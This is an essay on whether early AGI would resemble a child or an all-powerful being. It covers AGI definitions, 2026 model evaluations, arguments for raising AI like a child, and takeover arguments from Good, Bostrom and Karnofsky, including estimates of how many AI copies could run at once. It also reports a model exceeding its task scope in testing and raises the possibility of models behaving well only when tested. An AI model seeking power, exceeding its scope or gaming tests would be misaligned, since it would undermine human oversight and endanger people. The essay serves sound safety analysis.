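# Would an early artificial general intelligence resemble a child or an all-powerful being?

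## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual tasks people do, at about human level or above. People who prepare for AGI have very different expectations of the first such systems. Some expect something like a child, which would be weak, immature and open to teaching. Others expect something closer to an all-powerful being, which could defeat all human opposition on arrival or after a very short period of further growth. A third, less dramatic expectation is a capable but unreliable system that does most of its harm by mistake.

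The choice between "child" and "all-powerful being" combines at least six questions, and a system can be childlike on one of them and nothing like a child on another.

### Six scales

Ability is how well the system performs the tasks people give it. Evenness is how similar its performance is across different kinds of task, so a system has uneven ability if it is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. Reliability is whether the system does a task well every time or only sometimes. Its behaviour may serve one consistent goal or several that conflict. Growth is how fast it becomes more able. Openness to shaping is how far people can teach, correct or stop it.

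| | Human child | Chess program | Large company | Imagined superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Below adults at most work | Above everyone at chess, nil elsewhere | Above any one person at many kinds of work | Far above every person and organisation |
| Evenness | Uneven: learns fast, plans poorly | As uneven as possible | Fairly even, since it can hire for its gaps | Even |
| Reliability | Low | Very high within the game | Middling; procedures catch many errors | Very high |
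| One goal | Wishes shift by the hour | Winning, always | Roughly profit, with departments at odds | One fixed goal |
| Growth | Slow, over some two decades | Only when programmers improve or retrain it | Over years | Perhaps weeks or days |
| Openness to shaping | High | Complete | Partial, through owners, courts and customers | None once it has the upper hand |

These judgements are rough, and several are debatable. The child's uneven profile follows the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes young children as fast and flexible learners whose quickly changing minds make them poor long-term planners. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, puts the chess program Stockfish in its top class of narrow systems, above every human player. Yet Stockfish's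 programmers can rewrite it at will, which no parent can do with a child. The company is perhaps the most useful comparison, because it outperforms any individual across a wide range of work, yet people in its departments quarrel and a court can break it up.

Only the superintelligence is at the far end of every row, because people have imagined it that way. The word means an AI far more capable than any person or human organisation in nearly every field. This definition specifies the system's ability and, roughly, how even that ability is across fields, but not whether the system has a single goal or whether people can still correct it.

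The main disagreement is over whether the scales move together. People who hold the all-powerful picture usually think that a sufficiently able system will also repair its own weak spots, pursue its goals consistently, speed up its own improvement and resist correction. Those who hold the child picture expect low ability to come with high openness to shaping. Either view may turn out to be true of AGI, but the chess program and the company show that neither is logically necessary. Morris and colleagues mention a case that fits neither picture, in which a system acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning.

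### What counts as AGI, and therefore as early

An early AGI is one of the first systems to meet a stated definition of AGI, before extensive refinement or further growth. Which systems count as early depends on the definition.

The 2023 DeepMind framework separates the breadth of a system's abilities from their depth. A general system is "Emerging" if it equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, "Competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. To earn a rating, it must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, but it may be much better or worse on the rest. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI and found no system at the Competent level.

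They also placed other people's definitions on the same scale, and these fell as much as three levels apart. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the language models of 2023 were already AGI because generality was what counted, which matches the Emerging level. Shane Legg, who helped to popularise the term, defines AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, which matches Competent. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which matches Virtuoso.

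The level at which someone starts calling a system AGI also affects which danger looks typical. Morris and colleagues conjectured, without measurements, that Emerging and Competent AGI might carry out tasks incorrectly, that this risk would probably ease with Expert AGI, and that deception in pursuit of a wrongly specified goal would become a concern mostly at the Virtuoso level and above. If they are roughly right, someone who applies the term at a low level will say that early AGI blunders, and someone who reserves it for a high level will say that it may deceive, though the two may agree about every actual machine.

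More recent definitions try to replace the ladder with a measured profile of abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model of how human mental abilities group together. It adapts tests made for people and gives each ability a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory storage as a critical gap. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, uses its own set of ten faculties, including learning, attention, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition. It proposes comparing each system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system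 might beat the median person on all ten faculties, or reach the 99th percentile on all of them. The paper gives a protocol and some hypothetical profiles, but no scores for existing systems. Good tests of the four faculties named here were still largely missing.

The first AGI would be weaker if the bar were set at the Emerging level than at the Virtuoso level. But because a system's abilities can be uneven, whether a definition uses "most", "all" or an average matters about as much as how high it sets the bar. If a system must match the median adult on every ability, its worst ability will be the last to qualify, and by then its best ones may be far beyond any human. The first AGI under that definition could be formidable at mathematics or hacking and ordinary at remembering what happened last week. With an average, a system could score highly while lacking an ability entirely: if ten abilities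 had equal weight, perfect marks on nine and zero on the tenth would still give 90%.

Labels are a poor guide to how capable a system is. The preprint *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) has a level called "Baby AGI", one step below "Full AGI", but a system at that level must already improve itself at a set rate in several domains. People also often say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, as Agüera y Arcas complains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, an article by the journalist George Musser. A system with the intellect of an average person would be an AGI but not a superintelligence, as Bergmann and Downie (2024) note in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, their survey of definitions for IBM.

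### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The definition of early AGI matters because it determines what counts as evidence. Researchers can measure existing systems, but those measurements bear directly on early AGI only if the systems are early AGIs or closely related to them.

OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told a news conference that people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI did not formally make this claim in its launch materials, Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said outright that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*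 (2026) points out, and no generally accepted test exists.

The result that drew the most attention came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments where players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness (the software that connects the model to the game), which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

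Both scores are reasonable for different purposes, though critics treated the gap between them as a scandal. The lower score is the fair one for comparing models from different companies. The higher score has some merit for comparing models with people, since human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

Even so, ARC Prize declined to call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the benchmark covers closed, rule-bound puzzles. "We are not claiming that it is AGI," its president, Greg Kamradt, wrote, as quoted by Live Science. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims for language models, called the system impressive and probably an advance. But he objected that nobody outside knew how robust the new skill was, and he expected many problems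 with open-ended tasks in the real world. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had earlier set ten varied tasks and said that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that, by Marcus's count, Astra managed one or two.

OpenAI's charter offers another standard, and it is unclear whether Astra meets it. The model scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests whether it can automate a multi-step business workflow. These scores are shares of test tasks and do not show how often Astra would outperform a person at the same job, which is the comparison the charter uses.

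By November the argument had moved on to superintelligence. On the 20th Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, worked out with the company's model Claude. Two days later Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he named no model and gave no specific evidence. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports the reply from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who said that no machine can yet drive in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old does without training. Inc. Russia reports that the proof had passed a series of independent technical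 checks by 27 November, though the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for it, had not yet recognised it. According to the same report, Legg, one of the people who gave AGI its name, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, so he still spoke of it as a future development.

Musk and LeCun were mostly using definitions from different rows of the table. On the Emerging definition, early AGI has existed since 2023 and people can examine it. On the stricter definitions, Astra and its contemporaries are precursors. Precursors are decent evidence about unevenness and reliability, which people can measure now. They are weaker evidence about how a system would behave if it could defeat human opposition, because no system has yet been able to.

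### Inclination, convergence, takeoff and time horizon

What a system can do is separate from what it tends to do. Comparisons to a child or an all-powerful being both tend to blur this distinction, by treating weakness as innocence or power as hostility. Burnell and colleagues keep the two separate in their framework, using "propensities" for tendencies such as willingness to take risks. Astra showed its ability by scoring 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building software attacks. OpenAI also said that Astra never exceeded the scope of its task in the company's security evaluations, whereas its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in almost half of test cases. That claim is about propensity and suggests restraint, but it is a company's account of its own product on its own tests. Live Science reports that safety concerns later led OpenAI to abandon the planned rollout of the successor,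 GPT-6.1 Astra.

Instrumental convergence is the main argument for thinking that ability and inclination are connected. It holds that the same intermediate means are useful for many different final goals. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to run a warehouse cheaply would both get further with more computing power and more money, and both would fail if someone switched them off. Neither needs to want power for its own sake. The argument describes what would be useful to a system that pursues a goal, but doesn't predict what the system will do. The system will seek these means only if it plans far enough ahead to notice the advantage, cares about the goal consistently enough to act on it, and has no other goals, such as obedience, that outweigh it.

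Takeoff is the growth of AI from about human level to far beyond it, and most of the debate concerns its speed. A takeoff lasting fifteen years would give an early AGI something like a childhood, with time for people to study its mistakes. If takeoff lasts a month, the early stage hardly exists, and the difference between an early AGI and its near successor stops mattering for anyone who has to prepare. Morris and colleagues allowed that progress between their levels might not be linear, and that the ability to learn new skills might accelerate it.

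A time horizon, finally, is a way to put ability on a scale of hours. The research organisation METR introduced the measure in 2025. Researchers time skilled people on many tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and fit a curve for the model's chance of success against task length. In simplified form,

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, β is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, its 50% time horizon. Say h is 60 minutes and β is 1. The model then completes half of the one-hour tasks, but it reaches 80% success only on tasks of 15 minutes. The hours are human hours; the model itself may finish in two minutes or work all night. And a 50% horizon is a statement about a system that fails every other time at that length, so a long horizon can go together with a degree of unreliability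 that no employer would accept from a person.

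## Early AGI as a child: learning, upbringing and weakness

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed writing a program to imitate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one to imitate an adult mind, mainly because he expected this to save labour. He guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a person in a typed conversation, and he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would need fifty years, even if they discarded none of their work.

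Turing thought that an adult mind came from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He supposed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that the mechanism was simple enough for programmers to build, leaving the rest to a teacher. He did not expect the first attempt to succeed, so an experimenter would build a child machine, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because someone who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it.

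Turing's teaching would begin with rewards and punishments. Whatever happened in the machine just before a punishment would become less likely to happen again, and whatever happened just before a reward would become more likely. The machine would not need to feel anything. But rewards and punishments alone convey very little information, roughly one yes or no at a time, so the teacher would also need a language for giving orders, which the rewards would first train the machine to obey. Turing taught one small child machine a few things this way, but he thought his teaching was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

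He also made two remarks that matter for safety, though safety was not his subject. He said that a teacher will often know very little about what is going on inside the pupil, and that learned behaviour is never completely certain, because if it were, the pupil could not unlearn it. A machine that people can teach can therefore also unlearn what they taught it.

### The argument for a safe "baby AGI"

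*Safe Baby AGI*, a 2015 paper by Bieger, Thórisson and Wang, argues that a childhood would make a machine safer as well as cheaper to build. They were answering people who wanted to slow or stop AGI research until theorists could guarantee its safety. They replied that no such guarantee is possible, because a learning system's behaviour depends on its experience as well as its design, and even the full source code would not reveal how it will turn out. They concluded that researchers would have to build such systems, watch them and bring them up well. Their argument has five steps.

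1. The first AGI begins with little knowledge. Nobody can write down by hand everything that even a child knows, and a general system must cope with situations its designers did not foresee, so it has to learn.
2. It learns gradually from experience, because learning takes hardware, energy, time and the right data.
3. It is weak while it learns. A baby-level system cannot charm its guards into releasing it or hide how clever it is, and people would notice if it were gathering resources or studying warfare.
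4. Its teachers shape its values. They decide what it meets first, and they can train it in peaceful methods and teach it the risks of aggression.
5. So there is time to correct it. Even the most extravagant forecasts do not take a system from harmless to a threat to humanity's existence in a single step, and people can halt its development whenever they stop being comfortable.

Bieger and colleagues left out harm by people who misuse the system. They also doubted that a grown AGI would turn on humanity, since it might regard people as partners and a failed attempt could lead to its own destruction. The case for a safe childhood doesn't depend on how a grown AGI would behave.

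Whether an early AGI would resemble a child depends heavily on what kind of machine it is. Bieger and colleagues had in mind a system that starts learning when someone switches it on. The most capable general systems of 2026 are language models, which acquire most of their knowledge before anyone uses them.

### A childhood spent in training

A language model starts as a network of random numbers, and in that sense it begins with no knowledge. By its first conversation with a customer, it has been trained on more human writing than a person could read in many lifetimes.

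Bieger and colleagues themselves warned that a system that could both read and use the internet could acquire vast amounts of knowledge, and that people would have to keep it from doing so to prevent a sudden leap in ability. Developers of language models do nearly the opposite. They teach the model to read first, largely on text from the internet, and many then connect it to the live web. Bieger and colleagues also found it reassuring that an AI is unlikely to consider using skills in which it has had no training. But a language model has at least been exposed to descriptions of almost every skill, including deception and war.

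The protected period that resembles infancy now takes place during training. Developers can stop a run, test the model and start again from an earlier copy, which gives them more control than any parent has. But they know the model mainly through its test results. Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, and this applies to these developers.

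A model learns much more slowly after training. Ordinary use does not change its weights, the numbers that store what it learned. It can use what someone tells it during a conversation, but it loses that information afterwards unless the surrounding software saves it and supplies it again. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark built with more than fifty professionals, measures how well such saved notes work in office jobs. Each of its 120 tasks gives an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) a job with five consecutive assignments. Later assignments build on earlier ones, and the agent has to pass each one to reach the next. Its weights stay fixed, but it can save memories and reusable procedures.

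The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code running the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and completed all five assignments in 23.3% of the tasks. When agents failed, the testers also gave them a diagnosis of their mistakes and one more attempt. This raised the share of assignments passed by a median of only 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and software. However, the scores mix learning with skill, because an agent that lacks the skill for the first assignment never gets the chance to show what it would have learned from it.

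Other experiments have gone better. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), researchers gave an agent with fixed weights a memory of which of its attempts had succeeded and how people had corrected them afterwards. The agent then solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed. With Mistral Large, its success rate on a single attempt was 2.6 times that of a version that could only look things up in a fixed collection of documents. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) instead updated the weights while the agent was in service, and replayed old experiences to learn more from each one. On the one adversarial task tested, the agent forgot less and carried more over to later cases than when it kept its lessons only in the text it was given. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares the two methods under a common procedure, and its results suggest that further training can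 improve how an agent uses its saved experience.

Some systems learned from use in 2026, but unevenly and with far more help from engineers than a child needs. In *Learning on the Job*, two different models each benefited from the other's stored experience, a kind of transfer that is impossible between children. Good and bad lessons could therefore spread to every copy at once. If the experience is stored as plain-language notes, supervisors can at least read it. But replacing the model may not remove a harmful habit recorded in the notes, because the next model will inherit them.

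### Weak in some ways only

A human child is small, ignorant, unskilled and naive all at once, which is why its tantrums are tolerable. Bieger and colleagues assumed that an early AGI's weaknesses would come together in a similar way. The systems of 2026 do not fit that assumption well, because a system can be slow to learn a job and still be very good at breaking into computers. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on a test of building software attacks in the same season that the best agents were failing more than half of a set of office assignments.

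In a person, strength, intelligence and moral judgement grow at roughly the same pace, and anyone who gets authority over others has usually shown years of responsible behaviour first. In the "infant AI" scenario, developers would deliberately recreate this balance, which an AI would otherwise lack. They would start the AI with low intelligence and give it more computing power and trust as its judgement matured. Its teachers also wouldn't have to suspect it of feigning ignorance, as they might with a more capable system, because they would know in advance that it was ignorant, just as people know that babies are.

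It is unclear how anyone would build an AI with a strong grasp of moral concepts but weak technical skills. Language models learn both from the same text, and developers have no direct control that strengthens one while limiting the other. A company that tried would also have to accept a weaker product than its rivals'. And the AI's upbringing could go wrong, as a human child's sometimes does.

Gopnik has observed that children learn flexibly but plan poorly, and she told Scientific American that similar limits apply to machines. Engineers have long known of a limit that seems related. When a neural network trains on new material, the changes can overwrite what it learned before. Researchers described this effect in 1989 and now call it catastrophic forgetting. Keeping the weights fixed avoids it but makes the network less flexible. In this respect, a deployed language model is more like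 a well-read adult with settled habits than a child.

A system that learned as freely as a child would be easier for its developers to correct but also easier for others to corrupt, and new lessons might overwrite its values as well as its factual knowledge. If it also planned as badly as a child, a deliberate takeover would be less likely, because that requires long plans. But the trade-off between learning and planning may be weaker in machines than in people. Engineers can already combine a fixed model for planning with a separate memory for learning.

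### Whether upbringing would work on a machine

The most serious objection to picturing early AGI as a child concerns values. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, explained it with a story about a starship captain who finds a lever that makes an alien ship pass through solid objects. The captain pries off the lever and takes it home, expecting it to work on his own ship. Yudkowsky argued that loving parents are like the lever. Their effect depends on machinery inside the child, which an AI would lack unless somebody built it.

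Yudkowsky thought it would be easier to program kindness outright than to program a mind that becomes kind if people raise it well. An animal that grows a thick coat when the weather turns cold needs more genetic equipment than one that always has a thick coat, because it also needs a way to sense the cold and a link from that sense to its fur. People notice the changing weather and overlook the genes, which stay the same. Similarly, humans tend to return kindness for kindness because natural selection built that response into them over millions of years. Children even add structure that their surroundings lack, as when those who grow up hearing a jumble of half-languages come to speak a language with a proper grammar. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would still want to make paperclips, however gently it was raised.

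Even a machine built on the brain's principles would have the same problem. *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, the first post in a series by the AI-safety researcher Steven Byrnes, considers an AGI that learns and reasons with methods like the brain's. Byrnes expects its builders to leave out every part they can do without. Some highly intelligent people were born without a sense of smell, and some people hold down jobs without a cerebellum, so engineers would see little reason to copy those parts. He expects "radically nonhuman motivations" by default. A child's brain largely determines what the child finds rewarding, and parents supply only some of the inputs. If the builders omitted the drives that make a child care about approval, the machine could learn as fast as a child and still not care about parental approval.

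Byrnes thinks it more likely than not that people will eventually build an AGI close enough to the brain for this to matter. He also says that this hardly overlaps with the safety problems of language models, and supporters of upbringing have their best reply in the case of those models. Yudkowsky was writing about a program of unspecified design, whereas a language model has learned to continue human writing, which is full of people who respond to kindness, feel shame and keep promises. The model may have absorbed a working imitation of those responses even though nobody programmed them. Nobody knows whether the imitation would hold in a system much more powerful than today's.

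Developers then shape the model's character by further training, sometimes towards a written set of principles called a constitution. Few people dispute that this can change behaviour, but there is disagreement about how deep the change goes. OpenAI claims that Astra, unlike its predecessor, kept within the scope of its tasks, but this does not settle the question because it does not show which part of the training was responsible. The claim also concerns behaviour in tests, and a model can learn to behave well when tested, as a pupil can in front of an examiner.

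In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, a column for the Association for Psychological Science, Gopnik argues that if truly autonomous artificial agents ever appear, people will have to care for them much as parents, grandparents and teachers care for children. The usual plan is for a computer to learn what people want and then help them get it, but she doubts that this can work because people's wants conflict. For example, she would rather write her column than scroll through bad news, but she scrolls anyway. Caregivers have always had to raise intelligent, independent children who share their values and can also revise them. They do this by passing on what earlier generations learned while giving children a protected place to experiment.

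This is appealing, but all the successes she can cite are human, so it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection. Her account also includes the child's freedom to reject the parents' beliefs. A parent can accept a son becoming a vegetarian, but people who worry about AGI fear that it might reject the value of not harming humans.

Even people who like the family comparison disagree about how much freedom to give AI, and when. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) cites a version by Glenn, the head of the Millennium Project, in which today's narrow AI is a small child, AGI is a teenager and superintelligence is an adult. The paper instead proposes treating AI as a newborn at first, under the tightest control, and then loosening that control by negotiation, so that people and AI would agree on the AI's constitution together. The choice of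 age matters because a teenager is often as strong as its parents and has already formed many of its habits. On Glenn's version, most of the upbringing would be over by the time AGI arrived.

How long people have to correct an early AGI depends on how long it stays weak. In some ways, a company is better equipped to correct a model than a parent is to correct a child, because it can shut the model down, retrain it or restore last month's copy. It loses that advantage if copies of the weights are on other people's computers.

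### Hinton's tiger cub and his mother

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in an April 2025 interview that people today are like the owner of "this really cute tiger cub". He said they should worry unless they can "be very sure that it's not gonna want to kill you" once it has grown up. Nolan (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, reports that Hinton put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20% and called the figure a wild guess.

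Four months later, at a conference in Las Vegas, Hinton compared humanity to a baby and AI to its mother. He said that trying to keep AI submissive would fail because it would be much cleverer than people and would find ways round them. *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Egan's story for CNN, quotes him as saying that the only example he knew of "a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent thing" was a mother and her baby. He therefore argued that developers should build something like maternal instincts into AI, though he did not know how.

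Hinton's images of the tiger cub and the mother describe different times. The cub is the AI of today or the near future, still weak, and the mother is the superintelligence that he hopes will follow. In both, inborn drives matter more than upbringing. A grown tiger is dangerous by nature, however kindly its owner treated it, and the owner can learn very little from its early weakness. According to TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans* (2025), Hinton made much the same point about the mother in December 2025. He said evolution had put "a huge amount of work" into letting the baby control her, through hormones, rewards and a cry that she cannot bear to hear. He argued that an AI able to rewrite its own code would keep its concern for people, just as most mothers would refuse to have their instincts switched off. If one AI mother did turn bad, he said, the others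 might restrain her.

Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher and a long-time friend of Hinton's, told Egan that this was "the wrong way to frame it". She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity. She was disputing the aim more than the engineering, because even if the plan worked, people would be safe but, like a baby, would make none of the decisions. Emmett Shear, who runs the AI company Softmax, preferred collaborative relationships between people and AI to instilling human values. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that Hinton was still urging the maternal model in 2026. However, he has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

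When an interviewer asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on his mother-child proposal had begun, he answered "Not really". Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tried it on a very small scale. He argues that a machine must be a child before it can be a mother, because somebody first has to teach it to care. His simulated world contains a few people who get thirsty and a learning program, the "child", which can bring them water, replace poisoned water with clean, or do a task of its own for a reward. The child has two time steps to answer a request. While it is learning, a second program, the "mother", stops its harmful choices and does the right thing instead.

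Balogh begins with a proof that supports Yudkowsky. If a learner's goal and inputs leave out what happens to other people, it ends up behaving in exactly the same way whatever counts as harm. Care has to come from outside the learner's own objective. Balogh therefore fixes a definition of harm in advance and trains the child to score each action a in each situation s by how acceptable it is:

g(s, a) = 1 − C(s, a)

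Here C is the smallest amount of harm that the child can guarantee not to exceed if it takes that action and chooses well afterwards. If any actions score at least one half, the child must choose one of those. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. Carrying on with its own task makes nobody suffer immediately, but it leaves too little time to help safely, so it scores 0.2. Replacing the water scores 1 and is the only action allowed.

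The ban on low-scoring actions is essential. If the child only multiplied its reward by the score, a large enough reward would override its conscience. For example, an action with a reward of 20 and a score of 0.2 would come to 4 and beat a harmless action with a reward of 3. The ban rules out the low-scoring action however large its reward. In one experiment where the networks also kept learning, those with Balogh's protections caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

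This result is about as favourable to upbringing as the evidence offers, but it holds only under narrow conditions. Balogh did not test a child more capable than its mother, which is the case that worries Hinton. He also has no general result on whether the child would keep the mechanism if it could remove it, so Hinton's confidence on that point remains a conjecture. The guarantees cover only worlds whose relevant situations someone has described beforehand. Balogh's main world has 27 kinds of situation, few enough for a person to define harm in each.

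## Early AGI as an all-powerful being: the argument from superior intelligence

Alan Turing hoped to educate a machine as people educate a child. I. J. Good, a mathematician from Turing's wartime code-breaking team, imagined a machine that could far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity (*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, 1966). Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

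Irving John Good was hopeful about ultraintelligent machines. His paper opens with the claim that humanity's survival depends on building one early, and he called it the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

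### From a clever machine to a dominant one

Good said little about how intelligence would turn into power, but two later books address this. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked when a single project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. All three works share a line of reasoning with roughly five steps.

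1. People build an AI about as able as they are, including at AI research.
2. That AI, or a successor it helps to build, becomes far more able than any person or organisation.
3. This happens before rival companies, governments or other AIs can catch up.
4. So large an advantage in intelligence brings an advantage in money, weapons, access to computers and influence over people.
5. The system can therefore defeat all human opposition.

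Whether it would try is a separate matter, which depends on its goals.

None of these authors claims that the first AGI would be all-powerful. Good's argument begins with a machine that already surpasses everyone, which is a step beyond the first AGI. Bostrom considered takeoffs lasting anything from minutes to decades, and he thought a single project was more likely to dominate if takeoff was fast. A company three months ahead of its rivals could win outright if takeoff lasted a week, but over twenty years the rivals would have time to copy or steal its methods. Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim about superintelligence, which could be true even if the first AGI were weak and superintelligence took another generation to arrive.

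These authors do suggest, with varying confidence, that an AGI could soon lead to something all-powerful. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) reviewed the evidence for each stage separately, asking whether people would create human-level AI before 2100, whether vastly superhuman AI would then follow, and whether an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value. Their motto was the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's answer to whether computers would ever be as smart as humans: "Yes, but only briefly".

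People usually support the fourth step with the history of our own species. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it the gorilla problem, and Butterick retells it in *Domination*. The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the lineage that became human, and the future of gorillas now depends on what humans allow. This is fair evidence that an advantage in intelligence can lead to control, but weaker evidence that control comes quickly, because humans needed language, tools, large numbers and a very long time to gain it.

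Butterick himself thinks that a system could dominate people without being intelligent at all. He expects it to be "brutally stupid", like an advertising network that manipulates its users on a larger scale. He presents this as speculation and gives no evidence that such a system is coming. But if he is right, proof that early AGI is not very clever would be less reassuring.

### Self-improvement, speed and numbers

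Bostrom summarised the growth of a machine's intelligence in a short formula:

rate of growth = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do all the work, effort grows only as fast as they can hire and train researchers. Once the AI does most of the work, effort grows with the AI's own ability. If improvements stay equally hard to find, ability then grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If they become easier to find, it grows faster. But if the difficulty rises in proportion to ability, the two effects cancel and progress is steady. Good overlooked this last case when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) makes the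 same criticism, arguing that a machine that can design better machines will not set off an explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, or if a shortage of something else holds up the work.

Speed is a simpler advantage, though people often overstate it. Good expected computer components to switch perhaps a million times as fast as those of the brain. He also saw that the machine would not think a million times faster, because the brain does a great deal at once, and he concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too. Even a modest advantage would matter, since a system that thought fifty times as fast as a person could do about a year's desk work in a week. But it would still have to wait as long as a person does for bacteria to grow or for a government ministry to reply.

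The most important advantage of an early AGI may be the number of copies that can run at once. It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a scientist, and nobody can duplicate one, but once a company has trained an AI, it can run as many copies as its computers will hold.

A Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), *From AGI to ASI*, estimates how fast that number could rise. Over the past decade, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year and investment about 2.5 times, while better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these give a roughly tenfold yearly increase in effective compute, the amount of useful work the world's AI hardware can do. Ten more years at that rate would mean a 10-billionfold increase, enough to run 10 billion AIs for every one running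 today, which is more than one for each living person. Investment can hardly grow that fast forever, and larger models would use up some of the gain. Even if spending stopped growing, Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of running a given AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year, so work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

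In the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that AIs could take over without being superintelligent, because there could be so many copies of them. He considers only whether AIs could defeat humanity, not why they would attack. He imagines a system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more.

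Training such a system costs far more than running it, so whoever trained the first one would have the hardware to run a great many. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that each copy needs 10^14 operations a second. A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, which gives

10^30 / (10^14 × 3.16 × 10^7) ≈ 3.2 × 10^8

or about 320 million copies, each running for a year. That is more than 6% of the world's working-age population, and over a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and could look for ways to run more of themselves on the hardware they had.

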